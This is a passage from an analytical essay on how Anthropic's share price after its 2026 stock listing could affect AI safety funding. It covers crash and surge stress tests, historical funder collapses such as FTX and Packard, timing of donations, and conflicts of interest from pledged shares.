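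Some investors may have liked the delay. 정 mentions the view that stronger safety measures had made the company more trustworthy. But 정 also cites bargain-hunting, because the shares had traded below their listing price the week before, and a Reuters story that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in cybersecurity companies jumped, and Google's parent, Alphabet, gained 7.4%. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report from the first minutes of trading, doesn't mention the delay. It attributes the rise to rumours that November revenue had beaten expectations and to an analyst's forecast that Anthropic's annualised revenue would grow by about 10% that month from $81 billion.

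The size of the jump doesn't prove much either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that the shares had risen almost 11% on the previous trading day, before Amodei announced anything. After subtracting the Nasdaq's gain, the rise was about 9 percentage points on the Friday and 14 on the Monday. Since the shares rose 9 points without a training delay, they could probably have risen 14 without one.

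Two of these explanations have opposite implications for a safety funder. If investors were rewarding the delay, Anthropic's price rose because AI would advance a little more slowly and carefully, and holding the shares was mission leveraging. If they were excited about the encryption result, the price rose because Claude had become more capable and more dangerous, and the shares worked as a hedge. A rise caused by the revenue rumours would be evidence about Anthropic's sales but would have very little to do with safety.

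## What happens to safety budgets if AI valuations collapse?

A fund with 80% of its money in AI shares would lose about half its grant budget if those shares fell 60%, and funding for new projects would probably fall by much more than half. A 60% fall seems plausible, given that Anthropic's price dropped by a third within its first four days of trading.

### Anthropic's first two weeks

Investors in the listing paid $83 a share. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reports that trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, peaked at $115.10 and ended the day at $97.17. On 24 November the price touched $75.61 before closing at $81.91. The co-founders' pledge of about 1.35 billion shares moved with it:

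| When | Share price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price, 18 November | $83 | $112bn |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $150bn |
| Low on 24 November | $75.61 | $102bn |
| Close on 30 November | $106.45 | $144bn |
| Close on 3 December | $121.04 | $163bn |

Between the second and third rows, the pledge's value fell by $48 billion, about a hundred times what Coefficient and Longview together gave to AI safety in 2025. No safety group lost a grant, because the co-founders had not yet given the shares away and the lock-up kept them from selling. They had sold nearly $2 billion of stock in the listing, but that was less than 2% of what they owned.

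The shares recovered just as quickly. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that they rose nearly 50% in six trading days, and TMTPost's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨* reports that they reached a record $124.17 on 4 December.

The explanations for the fall in Anthropic's share price had little to do with AI becoming safer. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) describes a wider sell-off in technology shares and quotes a fund manager who thought the listing had been overpriced. Reuters notes that many investors also treat Anthropic as a stand-in for AI shares in general, so bad news about the industry can lower its price even when the company is doing well.

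Facebook's shares fell below their listing price on their second day of trading in 2012, and within four months they had lost more than half that price. They took over a year to return to it, and later made Moskovitz rich enough to fund most of today's safety grants. A donor can wait out a fall like that more easily than a research group that has to pay salaries every month.

### A stress test

Suppose a safety fund has $80 million in AI shares and $20 million in cash, and gives away 5% of its value each year. If the shares fall 60%, they are worth $32 million. With the cash, the fund then has $52 million, so its yearly grants drop from $5 million to $2.6 million.

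Other starting points give these yearly grants after the crash:

| Part of the fund in AI shares | Shares fall 30% | Shares fall 60% | Shares fall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.7m | $4.4m | $4.1m |
| 50% | $4.25m | $3.5m | $2.75m |
| 80% | $3.8m | $2.6m | $1.4m |
| 100% | $3.5m | $2m | $0.5m |

These figures hold only if the fund's other $20 million keeps its value. If that money were in ordinary shares, it would probably lose value in an AI crash too. A 25% loss on it would reduce the $2.6 million to $2.35 million.

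A fund can slow the cut by paying out 5% of its average value over the last three years. Ignoring payouts and returns, the 60% crash then works through like this:

| | Fund's value | Three-year average | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | $100m | $100m | $5m |
| Crash year | $52m | $84m | $4.2m |
| Second year | $52m | $68m | $3.4m |
| Third year | $52m | $52m | $2.6m |

Grantees receive $2.4 million more over the three years than they would after an immediate cut, and they have time to look for other money. But the fund has to spend its assets faster. The $4.2 million it spends in the crash year is 8% of what it has left, and it may have to sell shares near their lowest price to raise it.

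The cut also puts a young organisation applying for its first grant in much more danger than one with two years left on an old grant. Suppose the fund had already promised half of its yearly $5 million to groups on long grants. If it keeps those promises and cuts its budget to $2.6 million at once, it has only $100,000 left for new grants. That is 96% less than before, while total grants fall by 48%. Averaging would leave $1.7 million for new grants in the crash year and $900,000 in the next.

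### Todd's warning

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could hurt AI safety as the 2022 cryptocurrency crash hurt effective altruism, though probably less badly. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022. Todd put the chance of another such fall at about 15% in any year.

He took this estimate from the market prices of share options. Options cost more when traders expect bigger swings in the share price, so an analyst can calculate the expected volatility from an option's price. For Nvidia, it was about 60%. A share with that volatility and an average return of 10% a year has roughly a 15% chance of ending the year below half its starting price, if its price follows the lognormal distribution that Dickens also assumed. The chance is about 4% at 40% volatility and about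 28% at 80%.

If AI valuations have a 15% chance of collapsing each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one collapse in the next five years is about 56%.

Todd thought AI valuations could crash even if the models kept improving. He estimated that spending on AI chips made sense only if sales of AI software reached hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. If those sales merely failed to double in a year, investors might sell. He was not pessimistic about the industry, since about half of his own money in shares was in AI companies.

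The crash has not come, and sales have grown very fast. Anthropic's alone were running at $81 billion a year this autumn. But Nvidia's share price had fallen 28% by mid-November 2026, when *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour* (Phillips, 2026) found that options traders expected it to move 8.5% after the company's next results, twice the average move after the previous eight reports. This suggests that traders were more nervous than usual, but the report was also Nvidia's first since the removal of its chief executive, and a forecast for one unusual day can't be turned into odds for a whole year.

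Anthropic's shares are probably riskier than Nvidia's were in 2024. Their price moved by more than 10% on at least two of their first ten days. If their annual volatility were 80%, they would have more than a one in four chance of losing half their value in a year.

Todd also worried that a crash could damage the reputations of people who had warned about AI. The public might decide they were alarmists taken in by a bubble, and politicians might lose interest in regulating AI. If donors changed their minds for the same reason, they would cut their safety grants by more than their wealth had fallen.

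### FTX and the Packard Foundation

Two earlier funders lost most of their money when a single holding collapsed, one within days and the other over three years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth behind the FTX Future Fund | About $16bn (early November 2022) | Almost nothing, within days |
| Its grants | $160m by 1 September 2022 | None |
| Its staff | A small team | None |
| Packard Foundation's assets | $13.1bn (1999) | $4.8bn (end of 2002) |
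| Its grants | $616m (2000) | $200m (budget for 2003) |
| Its staff | 160 | 100 |

The Future Fund had no endowment. It said at its launch in February 2022 that its parent foundation got its money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reports that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for work on AI.

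When FTX failed in November, the fund's whole team resigned. They warned in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had committed (Fortune, 2022). The news organisation ProPublica, which had a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, learned that its payments for 2023 and 2024 were on hold. It told its staff that it would pay for the work in other ways, which a new safety group with one funder could not have done.

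FTX also owned just under 8% of Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million. The administrators who wound up FTX sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors. That was a good reason to sell early, but even if later share issues had reduced the stake to 3%, it would have been worth about $45 billion at Anthropic's listing price. A donor whose other investments fail may likewise have to sell AI shares, however well the AI company is doing.

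The Packard Foundation is a better example of a crash without fraud. David Packard, who co-founded Hewlett-Packard, had encouraged the trustees to keep the company's shares, and they did. When technology shares fell after 2000, Hewlett-Packard's dropped by 74%, according to The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003). The foundation's assets fell by nearly two thirds.

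Funders with broader holdings lost much less. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No More Wiggle Room* found that Packard lost about 23% in 2002 alone, while the median loss among 131 large grantmakers was 9%. Two decades later, the Packard Foundation (2021) reported assets of about $9.1 billion, still well below the 1999 peak, although it had made grants every year in between.

The way Packard cut its spending resembles the stress test. The table combines figures from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003) and *Foundation Assets Sag*. The payments for 2002 and 2003 are the foundation's forecasts.

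| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grants | $455m | $229m | $200m |
| Payments on new and old grants | $463m | $406m | About $400m |

Packard honoured all its existing multi-year grants, so its payments fell by little more than a tenth while new grants fell by more than half. To do this, it had to pay out 8.6% of its shrunken assets in 2003, well above the legal minimum of 5%.

The foundation also cut some programmes more than others. A children's hospital named after Packard's wife kept a $230 million grant, and an ocean research institute he had founded got $32 million for the year. Arts groups received $3.5 million, down from $15 million in 2001. The foundation ended a programme worth more than $20 million for science teaching at Native American colleges, which few other donors were interested in replacing. A consultant who had worked with the foundation complained that it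 was protecting the family's favourites while cutting work where money mattered more.

Donors who have to cut their giving could either protect AI safety or drop it. Some Anthropic employees took the job because of AI safety and might protect it above everything else. A donor who added it to a list of charities during the boom could easily drop it first.

The media owner Ted Turner was closer to the position of Anthropic's co-founders, because he had promised money that he still held in shares. He had pledged $250 million over five years to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and $1 billion over ten years to support the United Nations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt-Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities* (2002) reports that the value of his AOL Time Warner shares fell from nearly $7.5 billion to about $1.6 billion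 in a year. He kept his promises but spread the payments over several more years. His family foundation cut its staff from 19 to 6 and stopped considering new requests for the following year.

Charities with many funders coped better. One farm policy institute lost a $50,000 grant from Turner's foundation, but it had about 80 funders and a budget of millions. The Gates Foundation, which had moved most of its money out of the stock market, was doubling its grant to a women's rights fund that both Turner and Packard supported. Having several funders helped less when they all lost money at the same time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Packard’s Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert* describes a think tank that got only 8% of its $7.9 million budget from Packard, but whose other funders were also making cuts.

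An AI safety group with grants from an Anthropic co-founder, twenty Anthropic employees and Jaan Tallinn could still depend largely on Anthropic's share price.

### Does the need fall too?

A crash in AI shares might slow AI itself, which could reduce the risks that safety donors are trying to address. The fall in AOL Time Warner's shares had no such effect on the danger from nuclear weapons. AI labs pay for much of their computing by selling shares and borrowing, and both become harder when investors are frightened. Dina quotes the analyst Fiona Cincotta, who thinks a slowdown in building data centres could affect how fast Anthropic develops.

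Todd thought a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but would hardly change his view of how much money AI safety should get.

The dot-com crash offers some support for his view. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but the number of internet users worldwide grew by more than half over roughly the same period. Many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, but other companies kept using their cables. An AI crash would leave the trained models and data centres in place too. Google could keep paying for research out of its advertising profits, and governments might take over some projects that private investors abandoned. A lab short of cash might even become more dangerous if it cut its own safety research or released products too early.

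Dickens's simpler model gives a rough idea of how far the need would have to fall. It calculates the remaining harm as the size of the problem divided by the money. Suppose all AI safety money shrinks to 52% of its former level, like the fund in the stress test. The problem sizes below are invented, and everything is relative to its level before the crash.

| After the crash | Size of the problem | Remaining harm | Good done by one more dollar |
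|---|---|---|---|
| AI research stalls | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| AI slows somewhat | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 |
| AI carries on as before | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The world is better off only in the first row, where the problem shrinks by more than the budget. The problem would have to shrink by 48% to break even, which is a lot to expect from a two-year delay.

An extra dollar does more good after the crash than before it in all three rows, including the one where AI stalls. In that row there is less safety work to do, but funders have lost so much money that they can't afford some of the best projects. On these assumptions, the problem would have to shrink by about 73% before an extra dollar did less good than it did before the crash. The dollar might also do more good than estimated here, because labs that were laying people off would no longer outbid safety groups for researchers. The funders able to hire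 those researchers would be the ones whose money had not been in AI shares.

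## What happens to safety budgets if AI valuations surge?

If Anthropic's share price doubled from its listing level, the co-founders' pledge would be worth $224 billion instead of $112 billion, but safety groups could not do twice as much work the following year. They would first need more researchers, and funders would need more people to choose grants. A surge would also make most safety donors richer at once, which makes AI shares a weaker hedge.

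### Where the $37 billion comes from

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, reached her total of $37 billion a year by adding up three holdings at the valuations of May 2026:

| Holder | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850bn | About $220bn |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their 13% of $900bn | About $90bn |
| Anthropic employees' donor-advised funds | An older estimate of $20bn–$40bn, raised for the higher valuation | About $60bn |

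That makes $370 billion, and Ransohoff assumed the donors would want to spend 10% of it a year. She considers this cautious, because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. If valuations doubled and donors spent 15%, the same calculation would give about $110 billion a year, which she rounds down to $100 billion.

Her total has held up so far. At Anthropic's listing price, the founders' and employees' pledges and the match come to $178 billion, and adding her OpenAI figure gives almost $400 billion. But about 60% of her total belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will set its own priorities.

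The spending rate is less certain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion held in July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich objected that even in earlier waves of philanthropy the wealthy gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. On $370 billion, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion. But his figure seems to describe what rich people give out of their whole fortunes, and much of this money already belongs to a foundation or a donor-advised fund. His warning applies better to the co-founders, who still own their shares.

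Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told the same audience that 10% was not a crazy assumption but that the range of possible outcomes was very wide. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked him how large Coefficient might become. Berger answered, "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

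Ransohoff thinks American charities as a whole, which already receive about $600 billion a year, could probably take another $50 billion. But she doubts that there are $50 billion worth of projects these particular donors would want to support. An essay in Fortune (2026) replies that the country's 1.8 million nonprofits can use the money now, without any new infrastructure. That is a fair point about job training or food banks, but it applies much less to AI safety, where a donor can choose among perhaps a few hundred groups, most of them small and young.

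### Why the field can't spend it straight away

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) narrows Ransohoff's total to AI safety alone, using a scenario model that counts only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In its base case, the money available for safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly. Unused money reaches around $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field can't use a full year's money until 2033.

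The model already seems to underestimate how fast the field can grow. It starts from $220 million in 2025, when Coefficient alone committed $351 million, and Coefficient's forecast for 2026 exceeds the model's limit on what the entire field can use in 2028. Some of that difference arises because a three-year grant is counted in full in the year a funder commits it. The general pattern is still plausible, because a research group can't double in size within months, as a share price can.

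Grantmakers are the scarcest staff. Coefficient's May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes ungranted for another year. Giving away Chuzeville's $6.84 billion would take about 230 grantmakers at $30 million each, or about 70 at $100 million each. Coefficient has about 180 staff, many of whom work on global health, farm animals or other causes.

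A commenter who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five groups, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. His fund hires people for a month or two to find promising groups that are short of money, and moves millions of dollars that way. If that works, Coefficient could surely do the same.

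The Coefficient manager who replied said a good group might still have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want funders other than Coefficient, or be waiting for someone at Coefficient to find time to reassess it. It may also be able to use more money, but not well enough to beat Coefficient's other options. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time creating organisations, which involves working out what is missing, sketching a project and persuading someone to lead it. That takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

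So some of the shortage depends on how strict funders are. A funder with more money than it can carefully give away should accept weaker projects and check them less, and a surge would push funders to do so. But careless grants in this field can do harm as well as waste money. Another commenter pointed to Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight.

Groups that receive grants still have to hire. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and has been encouraging grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. Computing power is easy to buy quickly. Higher pay can attract people from AI companies, but it may only move researchers from one safety group to another, in which case the field spends more for the same work.

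### How funders are preparing

Coefficient is responding by expanding the field before the new donors arrive. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years, as Epoch roughly triples its capacity.

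Coefficient has also cut its own procedures, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with Coefficient, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A new programme, Project Tailwind, looks for potential founders of safety organisations, especially among staff at AI companies.

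New donors could save time by handing their money to Coefficient Giving or a similar organisation. Reich, a critic of large-scale philanthropy, nonetheless recommends this. In his experience, Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an existing funder avoids this trade-off. Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than its main funders, over twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

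But Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow his organisation's advice. New funders also compete for the same few experts. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen, one of Coefficient's senior people, to lead its work on diseases.

### When everyone owns the same shares

The example of a single $100 million fund treated the value of a dollar as fixed in each case. That is reasonable for one fund among many, but not for the whole field, because a surge in AI shares increases the total that safety donors can spend.

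Suppose all AI safety money forms one pot, worth 100 today. As in that example, AI shares are equally likely to double or halve, and a diversified portfolio grows to 1.25 times its value. The good the money does rises with its logarithm, so each doubling of the pot adds the same amount of good. More is at stake when AI moves fast, so that case has a weight of 3 and the slow case a weight of 1.

If a fraction *f* of the pot is in AI shares, the field ends up with 125 + 75*f* in the fast case and 125 − 75*f* in the slow case. The average good is:

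½ × [3 × log(125 + 75*f*) + log(125 − 75*f*)]

With a logarithm, the next dollar does an amount of good equal to the weight divided by the size of the pot. Every dollar the field moves into AI shares adds 75 cents in the fast case and costs 75 cents in the slow one. The field should therefore keep moving money until the next dollar does equal good in both:

3 / (125 + 75*f*) = 1 / (125 − 75*f*)

This gives *f* = 250/300, or 83%. The field then has 187.5 in the fast case, where money counts three times as much, and a third of that, 62.5, in the slow case.

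The best holding of AI shares falls quickly if the fast case matters less. For each choice, the last three columns of the table show the steady growth that, if it were the same in both cases, would do as much good on average.

| Weights, fast and slow | Best holding of AI shares | Best mix | Only AI shares | No AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 83% | 1.42 times | 1.41 times | 1.25 times |
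| 2 and 1 | 56% | 1.32 times | 1.26 times | 1.25 times |
| 1 and 1 | 0% | 1.25 times | 1.00 times | 1.25 times |

If the weights are 3 to 1, a field that held only AI shares would do almost as well as one with the best mix. At 2 to 1, it would do hardly better than a field with no AI shares, and at equal weights it would waste a fifth of the value of its money. Nobody has measured these weights, so a funder's confidence about the right holding depends mostly on confidence in assumed weights.

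Even if the fast case counts three times as much as the slow one, the next donor should stay out of AI shares if everyone else is fully invested in them. Total funding would be 200 in the fast case and 50 in the slow one, so the next dollar would do 0.015 units of good (3/200) in the fast case and 0.02 (1/50) in the slow one. On average, a new donor would do about 9% more good with a diversified portfolio than with AI shares. The whole field should hold only AI shares only if the fast case counts at least four times as much as the slow one.

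Using a logarithm assumes that the value of each further dollar falls fairly slowly. In Dickens's model, where it falls faster, the best holding at 3 to 1 was only about 45%.

Limits on spending lower the best holding further. If the field could use no more than 150 before the critical years were over, the best holding at 3 to 1 would be 33%, which is just enough to reach 150 in the fast case. More AI shares would add money that nobody could spend in time, and would increase losses in the slow case. If the Public Benefit Fund paid for any safety work, it would add to that surplus, because Anthropic's board can give it more shares as the price rises.

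Safety donors manage their investments separately. An Anthropic employee with pledged shares mostly holds them because of where she works, and a lock-up may prevent her from selling. Donors whose money is outside AI companies can most easily improve the field's overall mix of investments.

### Should other donors give now?

Those donors also have to decide when to give. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's budget, a donor gains from waiting only if her investments grow faster than that budget, leaving aside changes in the problem itself. In Chuzeville's base case, the money available grows nearly 17-fold between 2027 and 2028. No sensible investor expects a return like that, and if the field can't spend all the money in 2028, an extra dollar given that year would go unspent until later.

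Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio made this argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) and concluded that he should probably give more that year. He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or take a long time to go public, and that its employees might want to fund other things. The company went public less than a year later, but it is still uncertain what its employees will want to fund.

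Coefficient agrees with him. It says groups need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Berger advises anyone with available cash to spend it faster, partly because the best funding opportunities may be gone once the new donors arrive.

Some opportunities also expire. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because the midterm elections and the government's developing position on AI would shape what politicians campaign on in 2028. The midterms are now over, and money still under lock-up could not be spent on them.

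A comment on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* uses invented numbers to show how a donor might choose between giving now and waiting. The commenter values $1 for his favourite project now as much as $1.70 for it in a year. But he might find a better project by then, so he values $1.70 reserved for this one the same as $1.40 he can spend on anything. He should wait only if he expects his money to grow by more than 40% in a year. Dickens assumed that AI shares would grow by 7%.

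The philosopher Will MacAskill takes the opposite view, arguing that large donors should invest now and do most of their giving during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. In a draft, he estimated that a large donor might give away about 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* puts the right figure at 30% to 50%. It accepts that AI investments could do extremely well, but argues that charitable funding will probably grow even faster.

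They also object that some work can't be hurried, however much money there is. For example, researchers who want to know which crops would survive a nuclear winter have to wait for the plants to grow. This objection is strongest for this kind of preparation. MacAskill's advice makes more sense for research that AI systems could do cheaply in a few years, provided the donor can still sell the shares and make grants when events are moving very fast.

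### Paying for what the new donors won't

An early donor could also choose work that the new money is unlikely to fund. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* recommends lobbying. It compares the more than $100 million that technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which it describes as the biggest AI safety group of its legal type. The companies lobby about many things besides AI safety, but the gap would still be large if only a tenth of their spending concerned AI safety.

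The difference comes from US law. Ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3)s after a section of the tax code, may lobby only a little and may not support candidates. 501(c)(4)s can lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction. Most private foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching programmes rarely or never fund 501(c)(4)s. Much of the promised Anthropic money has to go through those channels.

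The essay calculates what the lost deduction costs. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity can deduct all but the first $25,000. At 35%, that saves her $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. If she gave that $658,750 to a lobbying group instead, each dollar would have to do at least 1.5 times as much good for lobbying to be the better choice. For an early Anthropic employee, lobbying would have to do much more good per dollar than that, because the company adds three shares for each pledged share only if the pledged share goes to charity. It therefore makes sense for donors without a match to fund the lobbying.

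One reader of the essay thought the choice between research and advocacy mattered more than a group's tax status, because charities that campaign publicly about AI, such as Palisade and PauseAI, are also short of money, though he was not sure this would still be true in a year. Another pointed out that the essay had undercounted Coefficient's policy grants. Its search for the word "policy" had turned up only three among 158 grants in 2025, and the reader listed five more of over $1 million each. The essay's author accepted both corrections but noted that all five had gone to ordinary charities.

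Some AI money is also reaching lobbyists. Public First Action, one of the groups the essay recommends, had received $20 million from Anthropic when the essay appeared, and that amount has since doubled. A donor looking for neglected work should probably look beyond the groups that an AI company is willing to fund.

### If the money doesn't come

This advice depends on a windfall that may be late or small. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. A safety group that doubles its staff in 2027 because it expects money from Anthropic donors in 2028 would be relying on them before they had given anything.

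Giving early can still be right for a donor who seriously doubts that new money will arrive. Suppose the field's budget will be five times as large next year if the money arrives, and unchanged if it doesn't. A dollar held until then would do a fifth as much good as a dollar given now if the money arrives, and the same amount if it doesn't. If the chances are even, the held dollar would do 60% as much good on average, so the donor's investments would have to return 67% to make up for waiting. If the chance of new money is only one in five, they would still have to return 19%.

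But AI shares might crash instead, in which case the new money wouldn't arrive and the old budget would probably shrink too. If that budget halved, a dollar kept outside AI shares would do twice as much good as it does today. If a surge and a crash were equally likely, a dollar held back would do 1.1 times as much good on average as a dollar given now, so waiting would be slightly better even if the money earned nothing. A donor without AI shares who gives everything away this year helps the field prepare for a surge, but would have nothing left to give after a crash.

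## Do the shares bias what funders and grantees do?

The shares give people a reason to be biased, but nobody has shown that the shares have changed a grant or a research finding in AI safety. Donors have not yet granted most of the Anthropic money, so its effect on grantees would be hard to see now, even if it turns out to be large.

### A conflict of interest without selfishness

Suppose a proposed US government rule would delay Anthropic's next model and lower the company's share price by 10%. At the listing price, the co-founders' and employees' pledges and the company's match are worth $178 billion, so charities would lose $17.8 billion. If 5% of the money was going to AI safety, the field would lose $890 million, nearly twice what Coefficient and Longview granted in 2025.

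A donor who plans to give away every share she owns therefore still has a reason to oppose the rule. If she cares only about AI safety, she should support it when:

*B* > *v* × *d* × *S*

*B* is the good the rule does directly. *S* is the value of all the shares promised to AI safety (here $8.9 billion), *d* is the fraction by which their price falls, and *v* is how much good each lost dollar would have done.

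She can reasonably count the loss, because it is real. She is biased if wanting the money makes her underestimate *B* or overestimate *v*. She could easily get *v* wrong, since the lost dollars are the last ones the field would have spent, and after a surge it might not have been able to spend them for years. *B* is even harder to judge, because two careful people could differ tenfold about how much good a rule would do. A slight preference for one answer could then settle the question without either of them noticing.

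Limits on AI don't always lower AI companies' share prices. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down worried some start-up customers. But Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay. A rule that hurt Google more than Anthropic might also raise Anthropic's share price. Anthropic shareholders therefore have a reason to prefer rules that suit Anthropic, and some of those rules may be strict.

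Share prices can affect people's judgement through three channels:

| Channel | Who has the conflict | What they lose if the price falls | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth | Employees, founders, investors | Their own money | Selling the shares or giving them up |
| Pledged wealth | Anyone who wants the causes funded | Grants to those causes | Very little that one donor can do alone |
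| Dependence on donors from one company | Safety groups and their staff | Salaries and future projects | Enough income from unconnected funders |

Ruth, the invented engineer who pledged half of her 10,000 shares, has the first two conflicts. If the price falls 10% from the listing level, she loses $41,500 of her own money. Her pledge and its match fall in value by $166,000, and all the employees' pledges and matches together fall by $6.6 billion.

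A safety group can have the third conflict without owning any shares. Transformer reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff might well pass that test, even though it could lose much of its income if the share price fell. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, suggested that employees might fund such reviewers. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2025), and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

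### Does one person's stake matter?

One Anthropic employee answered these worries in an online discussion about whether safety-minded staff should hold shares. The employee had made what they called a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, the most the company would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. They accepted that they were biased by having pledged money that depends on Anthropic's success. But they argued that their own shares add very little to this bias, because colleagues who together hold far more equity want to fund much the same causes. They said that without any shares, they would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed.

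If Ruth gave up her shares, she would have almost exactly the same altruistic reason to want a high share price, because her pledge and match are about 1/40,000 of the employees' total. Even if only 5% of her colleagues' money went to causes she cares about, hers would be about 1/2,000 of that amount.

The argument is weaker for a co-founder, whose pledge of about $16 billion is 9% of the $178 billion. Co-founders also have much more say over what Anthropic does.

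If her colleagues' shares create the conflict of interest, an employee can't avoid it by refusing her own. A safety researcher who has never worked at Anthropic but hopes its donors will fund her field would have the same conflict.

The argument covers only the pledged money. When the price falls, an employee bears the whole loss on the shares she keeps, however many her colleagues own. The employee in the discussion doubted that the shares they kept had influenced them much. They said that pledging half had been an easy decision, and that someone who cared a lot about the value of their equity would have put more effort into saving tax. They couldn't remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside Anthropic for something that would lose it business.

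Another participant objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders might reasonably suspect this, but thought that social surroundings distort judgement far more. They thought choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times as much effect on how a person thinks about AI as owning shares. Nobody has measured either effect, and the two are hard to separate at a company where most of an employee's colleagues own the same shares.

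The employee had thought about giving up all their equity, mainly so that Anthropic would have at least one person who was visibly free of this bias. Participants disagreed about how much that would help. Inside the company, a warning may be more persuasive from someone who will also lose money if colleagues act on it. But outsiders find it harder to tell what is in Anthropic's interest, and many already think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

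### Will the donors think alike?

The employee found it reassuring that colleagues would fund similar causes, but an essay that circulated among effective altruists in spring 2026 describes this similarity as a danger. Anthropic's staff share information, friends, donor advisers and a financial interest in the company, so the essay predicts that their separate funding choices will converge enough to shape the whole field, even if nobody coordinates them. Evaluators and alignment researchers whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans would be well funded, while groups that want the company to slow down or stop would get little money.

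Staff seem to talk to each other about their giving. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes a writer who spoke to dozens of employees and found that their conversations about the listing were most often about where to donate their shares.

The essay defines a group as captured by its donors once its need for their money makes it less able to publish findings that would hurt them, even if no such finding has come up yet. It doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. An institute funded by the company whose drugs it tests has the same problem, even when the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

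But donors could also converge for reasons unrelated to their shares. One reader pointed out that people who think working at an AI lab is a good way to make AI safe are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, so its staff tended to share this view before they joined. Many of them would probably fund technical research over protests even if their savings were invested elsewhere. If so, selling the shares would not change their grants, though a critic who thinks this approach to safety is wrong would still object to them.

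The essay offers three predictions for the next five years. Each could come true without any bias:

| Prediction | How it could come true without bias |
|---|---|
| More than 40% of safety nonprofits' funding comes from Anthropic shares | The shares are worth a great deal |
| Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development grow more slowly than the field | Donors honestly doubt that those limits would work |
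| METR grows more slowly than evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money | METR turns down gifts from lab employees |

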